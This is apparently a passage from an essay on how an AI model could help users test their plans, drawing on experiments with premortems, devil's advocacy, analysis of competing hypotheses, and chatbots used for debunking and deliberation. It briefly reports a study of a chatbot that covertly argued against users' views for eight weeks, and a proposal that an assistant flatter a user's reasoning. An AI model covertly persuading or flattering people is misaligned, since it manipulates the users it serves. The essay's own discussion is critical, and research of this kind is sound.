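Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Random picks would have produced about six in each group. The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These were off by an average of 26 percentage points in the trained group and 21 in the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the sum averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the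 untrained group.

The technique did make analysts much better at telling which facts were useful. Trained analysts' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for untrained analysts. But the trained analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them poorly, so the problem lay in how they combined the evidence. The technique has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, and only three trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. Most trained analysts also disregarded the counting rule, with just five relying on inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

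An assistant could prevent some of these mistakes by asking how common each explanation is before looking at the evidence, then applying Bayes' rule to the user's estimates instead of counting minus signs. It could also correct probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If someone gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 brings them to about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. This correction cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 13. But a similar correction also made random numbers more accurate, so the gain came from fixing the arithmetic rather than from insight into the tribes.

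Defenders object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about finding explanations to weigh, because the puzzle named all four tribes. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the technique gets people to consider a possibility they would have missed, which is mainly what the baker needs.

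Other studies offer only weak support for the technique. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that it reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Most users of an assistant resemble that group, but 24 people are too few to rely on. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias.

### The wider critique and the defenders' reply

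*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), by Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock, argues that most techniques, not just the analysis of competing hypotheses, treat a bias as if it had only one direction. For example, they push against overconfidence but include no check for whether they have made someone underconfident. This matters in practice because Mandel and Alan Barnes had already found that one group of real intelligence forecasts was underconfident.

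Their other objection is that breaking a judgment into many small ratings, though it looks rigorous, gives two people, or the same person on two days, more chances to answer differently. The tribe experiment supports this. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge.

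Heuer saw little need for experiments. In a 2010 online discussion, he argued that common sense was enough to show that starting from several hypotheses is better than starting from one. More recent defenders place less weight on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning open to inspection. A written analysis leaves a record that others can review and analysts can learn from once the outcome is known. Gustafson considers this worthwhile even if accuracy improves only a little.

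Such a record would also help the baker, who could reread the list of assumptions in six months and see which ones failed. But it is useful only if it shows how the person actually reached the conclusion, and for nine of the 25 trained analysts it did not. An assistant could at least point out the mismatch. Learning from the record also requires predictions specific enough to check, which may be why *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that analysts combine structured techniques with forecasting methods.

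### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams about to start a project. The user first describes the plan in enough detail to imagine specific ways it could fail. The assistant then names a future date and states as fact that the plan has failed by then. For the next couple of minutes, the user writes down every reason they can think of while the assistant waits. The assistant then asks whether anything else comes to mind and groups related reasons. The user picks the one or two that seem both likely and preventable, and changes the plan to address them. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, it can bring up the list again when the user returns after starting to carry out the plan.

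A premortem resembles the consider-the-opposite instruction, except that the user treats the bad outcome as a fact to explain rather than a possibility. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested whether this difference matters. They asked people to explain events that were described as either certain or only possible, and set in either the past or the future. People gave longer explanations with more concrete incidents when the event was certain, but whether it was set in the past or the future made little difference.

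Mitchell and colleagues studied what kinds of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that imagining an outcome makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes, though popular accounts of the premortem often cite it as proof of this.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 people to use one of several methods to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell further after a premortem than after a general critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone. Since nobody carried out the plan, we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

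Because explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, a premortem could lower confidence in a sound plan as well as in a bad one. An assistant could borrow Hirt and Markman's remedy of considering a second outcome. After asking why the bakery failed, it could ask the user to imagine that the bakery is doing well and explain what the baker did to get it there. Nobody seems to have tested this addition to a premortem, but it takes only a minute.

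### Devil's advocacy

The Catholic Church once appointed an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the modern procedure, a person states their view and their main reasons for it. Someone acting as devil's advocate then looks for the weakest reason and makes the strongest case they can for the opposite conclusion. The first person responds and, after the role-play ends, says which objections still stand.

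In a chat, either the baker or the assistant can argue the opposing case. If the baker argues for keeping their job, the exercise is a form of counter-attitudinal advocacy, and the assistant asks for a stronger argument when the baker offers a weak one. If the assistant argues for keeping the job, the baker replies to its arguments. The assistant should say clearly when it starts and stops playing a role, or the baker won't know what it would have advised if asked directly.

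An argument may be weaker when the person making it is only playing a role. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the role the researchers tested. In a related experiment published the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had dealt with the other side.

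An AI system instructed to disagree is an assigned dissenter, and users who know that it would argue just as readily for the opposite conclusion have a reason to discount what it says. But it can keep objecting without the risk of losing standing in the group, while a person who does so may become unpopular.

### When software takes the part

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Groups of people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They also saw predictions from a separate AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. Its predictions were right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offenses.

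Some devil's advocates argued against the prediction and others against the majority of the group. Some only asked questions at the start, while others joined the discussion and replied to people. The version that replied and argued against the prediction made groups significantly better at judging when to rely on the prediction. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect. Groups with the most successful version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a developer who went by user ratings alone would have discarded that version.

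A newer experiment showed a larger effect but is harder to interpret. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, GPT-5, which was not given the right answer, followed the chat. It could summarize the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for another candidate when people agreed too quickly.

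Without the software, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With the software, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each person privately. Most participants saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate messages. The software also made groups more likely to vote unanimously. Because a group succeeded only if all three members were right, some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment.

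People don't always find the extra thinking worthwhile. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of unequal groups discussed decisions alongside an AI devil's advocate. One said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought it was better to do without the AI and save the energy if the outcome would be the same.

A study of people working alone on an open-ended plan is closer to the baker's situation. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students only reflected on their work. Another 15 followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. The remaining 15 received objections from an AI agent, which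 spoke for those people in a deliberately adversarial tone. The agent raised four objections, let the student mark the useful ones, and then raised four more.

| Average per student | Reflection | Written steps | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

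The written steps did about as well as the agent at making students reconsider and edit their ideas, though with 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The steps also seem to have inhibited students. Those who followed them added significantly fewer ideas than those who only reflected, and three neither revised nor added an idea. The agent's objections were more specific, which gave students something to act on. When the agent pointed out that some older residents don't use smartphones, one student redesigned a chatbot to pass people on to a call center.

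Students called half of the objections useful and about a quarter not useful. They could also tell the agent which ideas to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they already had. Some had considered the risks and accepted them, but the option also lets a user shield a favorite idea from criticism. Han and Martelaro counted changes and collected the students' own ratings, so the study doesn't show that the edited designs would have served residents better. They also warn that designers may trust a design too much after it survives an agent's objections, since invented residents can't replace real ones.

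### Which procedures belong in a chat

The premortem is the easiest technique to justify because it needs no training, fits into one exchange, and suits the plans people often bring to an assistant. An assistant should use it to find problems to fix, and should not treat a drop in the user's confidence as a success. A short assumptions check is a reasonable next step when the user is about to commit a lot of money or time. Three or four assumptions are enough for most plans, since the aim is to find one worth testing before the user commits.

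Devil's advocacy is better as an option the user can request. The most encouraging results come from groups, where it can break up early agreement, but one person in a chat has no group to agree with. Specific objections still seem to help with drafts and designs, especially when the user can direct them.

The full analysis of competing hypotheses takes more effort than its tested benefit justifies. Even the small café example took 15 ratings, and the analysts' puzzle would take 48. By comparison, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which assessed about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. An assistant can keep the useful part of Heuer's idea without the table by asking the baker for another explanation of why the café closed, and then what they would expect to see if it were true.

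## Who should produce the counterargument, the user or the assistant

When an assistant notices a weakness in the bakery plan, it can ask the baker to look for it or point it out. Perkins's students and Koriat's volunteers came up with their own objections, so those experiments can't show whether somebody else's would have worked better. Recent experiments with chatbots come closer to an answer, and mostly suggest that pointing out the weakness works better when the aim is to change a belief, apparently because chatbots can supply facts that people don't know. That advantage probably shrinks when the important facts are about the user's own life.

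### Two theories that predict different winners

The theory of self-persuasion supports asking the user for the counterargument. People have no reason to suspect the motives behind an argument they thought of themselves, and they have already put some effort into it. If the baker says they have never baked for more than twenty people, they can't dismiss the remark as a chatbot's excessive caution. Research reviewed by Zhu and colleagues suggests that supplied arguments are easier to understand, but people think harder about their own arguments and come to see the issue as more important.

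The argumentative theory of reasoning, which Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in 2011, supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge what others say, and much less to find the truth alone. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, describe the process in two steps. A person first gathers arguments for what they already believe. Other people then check those arguments for weaknesses, an ability that Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance.

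On this view, myside bias is useful when people disagree but all want the right answer. Each person builds the best case for one side, so nobody has to research every side, and the group throws out the bad arguments. The bias does harm when someone reasons alone, since nobody is there to object. The theory predicts that the baker will be poor at finding faults in the plan but fairly good at judging a fault someone else points out. It would also explain why some of Koriat's volunteers wrote reasons in favor of their answers when asked for reasons against them.

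Neither theory deals much with information, which may matter more than who does the arguing. Asking people for objections to their own view can help them because they overlook things they know. A perfectly rational person would gain nothing from the request, because their confidence would already reflect everything they knew. But a new fact should change even that person's confidence, and it has to come from someone else or from research.

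### Arguing against a chatbot that agrees with you

Zhu and colleagues predicted that self-persuasion would be more effective, and registered that prediction before collecting data. Their 527 participants were American Republicans and Democrats who had to argue about a political question, such as whether all voters should be able to vote by mail. Most of them (469) argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes. Some defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it, and others had to attack their own view while the chatbot defended it. In the second case, a supporter of postal voting might list its dangers and get back good reasons to support it. The other 58 participants wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view.

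The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved toward the other side, how much more favorably people rated those who agreed with them than those who didn't, and how well people felt they understood the other side during the task.

| Did better | Did worse | Outcome | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side, with chatbot | Opposing side, with chatbot | Opinion moved toward the other side | 0.20 |
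| Own side, with chatbot | Opposing side, with chatbot | Dislike of opponents fell | 0.21 |
| Own side, with chatbot | Own side, alone | Opinion moved toward the other side | 0.43 |
| Own side, with chatbot | Own side, alone | Felt they understood the other side | 0.74 |
| Opposing side, alone | Opposing side, with chatbot | Felt they understood the other side | 0.53 |

People who defended their own view against the chatbot softened it more than people who argued against their own view. Budesheim and Lundquist's classroom debates had suggested the reverse. Perhaps people can safely argue for what they believe as long as a capable opponent answers them.

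The last row of the table shows that the chatbot hindered people who were arguing against their own views. Zhu and colleagues think this was because it eloquently defended what those people already believed. Someone who struggles to write two sentences against postal voting and then reads a fluent paragraph in favor of it has little reason to reconsider.

A smaller experiment fits this explanation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% after one that reinforced their view and 31% after a balanced one. The experiment had only 83 participants, so the gap between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance, though the gap between the disagreeing and balanced ones probably isn't.

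So Zhu's experiment shows that self-generated counterarguments lose much of their force when a chatbot answers them, not that they are weak to begin with. An assistant can easily make the mistake of answering them out of kindness. If the baker admits that they have never baked for more than twenty people, and the assistant replies that many successful bakers started that way, it has argued the baker out of their best objection.

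The chatbot's tone also mattered. One version debated to win, while a collaborative version asked people to help it see what it was missing and looked for common ground. Among people arguing against their own view, the collaborative version reduced dislike of opponents more (*d* = 0.26) and made them feel they understood the other side better (*d* = 0.27). Tone made no clear difference to people defending their own view. Offering a £1 bonus for performing well made people arguing against their own view feel they understood the other side better (*d* = 0.28), but it didn't reduce their dislike of opponents.

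Many people also found the task hard or unwelcome, and 17.3% of those who were supposed to argue against their own view never did. Zhu and colleagues kept them in the analysis, which makes arguing against oneself look less effective than it is for people who try it. If those people gained nothing, an average gain of 0.20 across the group would mean a gain of about 0.24 (0.20 / 0.827) for everyone else. Leaving them out gave a similar overall pattern, though with less certainty. People who comply may still make a poor case. Han and Martelaro cite research showing that people who play devil's advocate in teams often struggle to argue points they don't believe, and so raise superficial objections.

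One result did favor arguing against oneself. Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own view with the chatbot scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about how often they try to see things from other people's perspectives. Their scores hadn't risen during the first session. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people forgot the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own. Psychologists call such delayed persuasion a sleeper effect.

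The evidence for the delay is weak. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, a third of the participants didn't return for the second session, and the essay group used for comparison had shrunk to ten people. Over the whole study, neither way of arguing with the chatbot produced a clear net change on this questionnaire.

The immediate benefits of arguing for one's own side didn't obviously last either. When those people came back two weeks later, their dislike of opponents had rebounded, although the questions now concerned a different issue. The softening also hadn't spread to three political issues that the conversation didn't cover. The essay groups were small from the start, so comparisons between working with the chatbot and working alone are less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds of chatbot conversation.

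### Questions that may weaken sound beliefs too

An assistant can also question a user without arguing for either side. Meyer, Enders and colleagues tested this on people who believed in a conspiracy theory in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024). Street epistemology means talking to people about how they came to believe something and how reliable their reasons are, without telling them they are wrong. The GPT-4 chatbot asked one question at a time and never stated a fact or an opinion.

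The survey had 2,036 participants. Most of them rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 (total disagreement) to 10, including claims that someone murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect his associates and that climate change is a hoax. The researchers excluded anyone who rated every theory below 6. For everyone else, they picked the theory rated closest to 8. One group discussed it with the chatbot for about five minutes, a second listed their reservations about it, and a third listed their reasons for believing it. Everyone then rated the theory again.

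Belief fell in all three groups. In Meyer and colleagues' published regression, the chatbot lowered belief by 0.03 points more than listing reasons in favor did, and by 0.24 points less than listing reservations did, on a scale of 0 to 10. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot had no measurable advantage over a text box.

The published conversations suggest why questioning may have done so little. One man believed someone had murdered Epstein. When the chatbot asked about his doubts, he said there was always a chance but that nobody would ever know the truth. When it asked whether any of his assumptions lacked evidence, he answered "No." He didn't have the facts that might have made him reconsider, and the chatbot could not give him any.

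Something other than the questions or the writing may have caused the fall. No group simply rated a theory twice, and the researchers had picked theories that people rated highly. Ratings vary by chance, so someone who usually gives a theory 7 might sometimes give it 8. High ratings are more likely to be above a person's usual rating than below it, so the next rating tends to be lower even if nothing happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean.

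The size of the effect depends on the first rating, *x*, the group's average rating, *m*, and the correlation, *r*, between two ratings of the same theory a few minutes apart. People who first gave a rating of *x* will on average give *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) the second time. If *m* is 4, *r* is 0.9 and *x* is 8, the second rating will average 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, a fall of 0.4 without any reflection. The regression implies that belief in Meyer's study fell by very roughly half a point, so noise of this size could explain most of that fall.

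The same formula might also explain why people with a strong general tendency to see conspiracies behind events showed no reliable fall in belief. Meyer and colleagues suggest that these people's beliefs are part of a worldview and therefore harder to change. But such people tend to give conspiracy theories higher ratings, so an 8 from one of them is less likely to be high by chance. If their average is 7, the formula predicts a second rating of 7.9, a fall of only 0.1. Without an untreated group, the study can't show how much each explanation contributes.

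This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between the three groups, because the researchers chose all the participants in the same way and assigned them to groups at random. The finding that the chatbot did no better than the written tasks still holds.

A fourth group listed their reservations about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories did. Regression to the mean could explain some of this fall too, but there is no evidence in the results that the exercise weakened false beliefs more than true ones. This is unsurprising, because the request for reservations is the same whether the belief is true or false.

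The finding is a reason for caution about having an assistant ask for counterarguments often. If the baker has correctly worked out that the rent is affordable, asking them to list doubts about it may make them less sure. Meyer and colleagues warn that a chatbot could lead people to question true claims in this way, at least in the short term. A supplied fact can also be wrong or misleading, but unlike a request for doubts, it gives the assistant or the user something to check.

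### Whether a chatbot improves on written questions

A later experiment included an untreated group, which Meyer's did not. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gave 1,173 Americans a neutral summary of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some people discussed their view with a chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. In both the chatbot and writing groups, people were asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and not to pressure anyone to change their mind.

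| After seven minutes | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between support, neutral and opposition | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |

Such ratings are unstable. About one in six people in the video group changed their answer within minutes, after only watching something irrelevant. Even so, the chatbot produced more reconsideration than the written questions did. People who used it also reported slightly more empathy for the other side (*d* = 0.15) and a slightly better understanding of its reasons (*d* = 0.17).

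People who answered the written questions ended with somewhat more extreme positions than people who watched the video (*d* = 0.14). The argumentative theory predicts this, because people who reflect alone may mostly rehearse the case for their own side. But the effect was small, and the researchers tested so many outcomes at this stage that one or two could easily look meaningful by chance.

Everyone then joined a text discussion in groups of three. Groups that prepared with the chatbot had better discussions than groups that prepared in writing (*d* = 0.27), according to a scoring system that gives credit for justified claims and respect for counterarguments. The scores came from the same language model that participants had talked to, which is a weakness, although the researchers checked them against a second model and human judgments. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose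 members disagreed.

By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot mainly led people to do earlier some of the rethinking that others did once they met someone who disagreed, and that it wasn't pushing them toward particular views. Rethinking earlier could matter more to the baker, who may not meet anyone who disagrees before signing the lease.

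Li's chatbot worked better than written questions but Meyer's didn't, and the reason is unclear. Li's used a newer model and asked people to imagine an opponent's reasoning, while Meyer's asked about reservations and hypothetical evidence. Li's participants had also just read a factual summary, which gave them facts to reason with. Li also counted changes in belief in either direction, which a good conversation might produce without lowering belief on average.

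Both experiments compared ways of asking users for counterarguments. Neither had a group in which the chatbot supplied them, so they don't show whether that would have worked better.

### Removing parts of a debunking conversation

The best evidence on having the assistant supply the counterargument comes from conversations designed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. An earlier study had found that a chatbot could do this unusually well. To learn why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 people in total, removing one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones were necessary.

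Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and wrote out the evidence for it. A language model summed up the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The results included only people who gave a rating of at least 50, and their average rating was above 80. In the standard version, a chatbot then replied to each person's reasons with evidence and arguments against them.

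| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot aimed to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them | 1 | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
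| Conversation about something unrelated | 2 | 1.4 |

The effect weakened greatly only when evidence and argument were removed. The one-message version also did surprisingly well, producing 79% of the full conversation's effect (10.4 of 13.2 points) after subtracting the 1.4-point drop that occurred without any debunking. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%, so conversation may still add something.

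The experiments could have missed other moderate effects. The first could reliably detect only changes that removed more than half of the standard effect. The experiments can rule out that a friendly tone or long replies produced most of the effect, but either could have contributed a little.

Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight persuasive strategies that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared in experiments with 76,977 people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), conversations that encouraged people to elaborate on the issue were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

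The 1.4-point fall in the unrelated conversations also gives a rough idea of how much noise might have affected Meyer's results. On Meyer's scale, it is 0.14 points, well below Meyer's falls of roughly half a point, which suggests that reflection did lower belief somewhat. But Costello's participants had chosen their own theories and had just written about them, so their ratings may have been steadier than ratings of Meyer's seven ready-made statements.

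Costello and colleagues also provide a partial check on whether explaining a belief weakens it. In one version, people rated their confidence in their theory before writing out the evidence for it. Their average was 82.5, compared with 80.5 among people who rated it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing out supporting evidence probably lowers confidence only slightly, if at all.

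After the standard conversation in the second experiment, average confidence in the theory had fallen from 80.5% (odds of about 4.1 to 1) to 65.9% (about 1.9 to 1). By Bayes' rule, a person who moved that far treated the chatbot's evidence as about twice as likely to exist if the theory were false as if it were true. The real evidence against something like a faked moon landing is vastly stronger than that. Telling people the evidence worked much better than anything else in these experiments, yet most people still believed their theory at the end.

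None of this shows that self-generated counterarguments fail, because no version of the conversation had people argue against their own theory. The version without evidence failed, but it is a poor substitute for that test. The chatbot still told people they were wrong, and it made a weak case using analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

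The researchers also had a model rate how much the chatbot used each of 16 techniques in its first message, including Socratic questioning. They grouped Socratic questioning with techniques for building rapport, and this group had no relationship with how far belief fell. This is weak evidence about questioning, since the chatbot had instructions to rebut people's claims rather than lead them through a series of questions. The ratings also can't separate the effect of questions from the effect of the rest of the message.

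The subject matter also favored having the assistant supply the counterargument. Conspiracy theories concern public events, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about these events, while most believers have read only one side. Someone who has never heard how hot burning jet fuel gets, or what that heat does to steel, can't use those facts in a counterargument, however skillfully an assistant asks for one. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts, then have some people use them to argue against their own view while others read the finished argument.

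Supplied facts have two further drawbacks. First, the assistant may be wrong. De Jong and colleagues point to research in which incorrect AI explanations often convinced people more than correct ones did, and in the *Levers* experiments, methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Second, people may not learn to challenge their own views. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling true from false. No one has yet shown that asking users for counterarguments teaches them more, though Perkins's course suggests that practice at finding objections can have a small effect.

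### Letting people argue their own side first

De Jong and colleagues propose using confirmation bias instead of fighting it, in a three-step process for someone preparing for a group decision. The person first works out a position without AI, so that the ideas are their own and don't drift toward what a language model tends to suggest. An assistant then helps them state the position clearly and find support for it. Finally, the assistant asks probing questions and presents common counterarguments, so that the person can fix weak points before the meeting.

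A baker preparing for a meeting with the bank could write down why the bakery should succeed, and the assistant would help turn that into a clear pitch. The assistant would then ask questions that a loan officer might ask, such as who covers the ovens if the baker is ill.

De Jong and colleagues report no experiment that tests this proposal. Two results offer some support. People in Zhu's study softened their views when they defended them against the chatbot, which suggests that defending a view doesn't necessarily harden it. Li's participants had better group discussions after preparing with a chatbot, though that chatbot didn't help them strengthen their case.

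The second step is the risky one. De Jong and colleagues want the assistant to lightly affirm the person's reasoning, which they openly call sycophancy. They expect this to make the person more invested in defending the idea, which is useful if the group will later attack it. They argue that the group should provide the real criticism, because a language model has no beliefs or stakes of its own and people may defer to it too readily. But many people who bring a plan to an assistant won't discuss it with a skeptical group afterwards. If the baker stops after the second step, they will have a more polished version of the same plan and more confidence in it.

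An assistant can keep the useful part of the idea by letting users explain their reasons before it challenges them, without praising those reasons. In Costello's successful conversations, every participant had also explained their theory and the evidence for it before the chatbot replied, so it could answer the reasons that person found convincing.

### Choosing between asking and telling

When an assistant has decided to raise a weakness, whether it should ask a question or state the counterargument itself depends mainly on who has the missing information. If the user has it, the assistant should ask. Only the baker knows the most loaves they have ever made in a day, or how their family would cope with a year of four o'clock starts. Asking also works well when users want to practice their reasoning, or when the question is one of value that no fact can settle.

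If the assistant has information the user probably lacks, it should share it. Suppose the baker pastes in the lease for the shop, and one clause commits them to five years' rent even if the bakery closes. The assistant should point to the clause and explain what it means. Asking "Is there anything in the lease that worries you?" would waste the baker's time, and they might just say "no." One message will often be enough, especially if it addresses something the baker has already said, such as their plan to try the bakery for a year.

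The assistant can also be open about disagreeing. Warning people that a chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to Costello's results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The amounts of argument weren't equal, because the covert chatbot had to wait for suitable moments. Still, the comparison gives developers no reason to think that hinting at an objection works better than stating it.

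Many plans need objections from both the user and the assistant, and then it usually makes sense to ask the user first. The assistant learns which risks the baker has already considered and doesn't have to repeat them. The baker also gets to share their own ideas before the assistant's suggestions can crowd them out. No experiment has compared the two orders, so the case for asking first rests on these practical advantages. When a delay could be harmful, for example if the baker is about to sign the lease that afternoon, the assistant should tell them about the clause first.

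Ordinarily, the assistant asks what would most likely have closed the bakery by next Christmas, and the baker says that they have never baked for more than twenty people. The assistant should take that seriously and not reassure them. It can then add the most important thing the baker left out, perhaps that their savings will cover the rent but not their wages. If the baker can't think of anything, the assistant should tell them about the wages instead of making them guess, and let them judge whether the problem is serious.

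## Conducting the conversation question by question

Once an assistant has decided to ask the baker for an objection, it has to word the question and respond sensibly to the answer. It can borrow questioning methods from teachers, philosophers and addiction counselors, but none fits perfectly because the assistant usually doesn't know whether the baker is wrong.

### Where the questions come from

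Socratic questioning gets its name from Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks people to define something they think they understand, such as courage, and keeps asking until their answers contradict each other. Teachers now use a gentler version. Richard Paul and Linda Elder sorted its questions into six kinds: what someone means, what they are assuming, how they know, how the issue looks from another viewpoint, what would follow if they were right, and whether they are asking the right question. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built all six into MAIKE, a chatbot that helps secondary-school students improve their essays. MAIKE chooses the kind of question before writing it, asks no more than one question per message, and has to respond to what the student just said.

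The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common types of everyday argument and gave each type critical questions that test where it tends to fail. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for checking the reasoning behind AI decisions, puts the number at about sixty. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. This is an argument from analogy, so it makes sense to ask whether today's weather is similar and whether the friend has similar skin. If the person had quoted a doctor instead, it would make more sense to ask what exactly the doctor said and whether other experts agree.

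*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) lists questions for 18 of these types, five of which cover things the baker might say.

| Type of argument | The baker's reason | A critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "My friends love the bread." | "How similar are your friends to the people who'd walk past the shop?" |
| Analogy | "My cousin opened a bakery and it's doing well." | "What's different about your cousin's town?" |
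| Expert opinion | "My accountant says it's a good time to start." | "What exactly did your accountant say, and about which kind of business?" |
| Sign | "There's always a queue at the coffee kiosk." | "Could there be a queue for coffee but not for bread?" |
| Practical reasoning | "I want to work for myself, so I need a shop." | "Is there another way to work for yourself?" |

A critical question points to a particular weak spot, so it gives the baker more to think about than "Why?" alone. The answer can also show that a reason is sound. If the baker's friends all commute from that station, their opinion is better evidence than it first seemed.

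Motivational interviewing began in the 1980s as a way of counseling problem drinkers. The psychologist William Miller, who later developed it with Stephen Rollnick, thought that arguing with clients about their drinking mostly led them to defend it. A counselor using his method asks questions that get clients to voice their own reasons for change, repeats those reasons back to them, and asks permission before offering information. Counselors commonly ask clients to rate how important cutting down is to them on a scale up to 10. If a client says 4, the counselor asks why it is a 4 and not a 1, because the answer will be a reason to cut down. Asking why it isn't a 9 would invite reasons to carry on drinking.

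An assistant can use the same device to draw out doubts. If the baker says they are 80% sure, "Why 80 and not 50?" prompts more reasons for the plan, while "Why 80 and not 100?" prompts the doubts they already have. The second question doesn't imply that the baker is wrong, since they have just said they aren't certain. But a counselor usually has a goal, such as less drinking, and chooses questions to further it. An assistant that did this to get the baker to keep their job would be persuading them without admitting it.

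### A tutor knows the answer

A math tutor who asks what happens if you divide both sides by three knows where the question leads and can tell whether the student has got there, so leading questions help the student avoid mistakes. An assistant discussing whether a user's bakery will survive doesn't know the answer, so it can't judge the conversation by whether the user reaches a particular conclusion. If it asks leading questions, it presents its own guess as something the user discovered.

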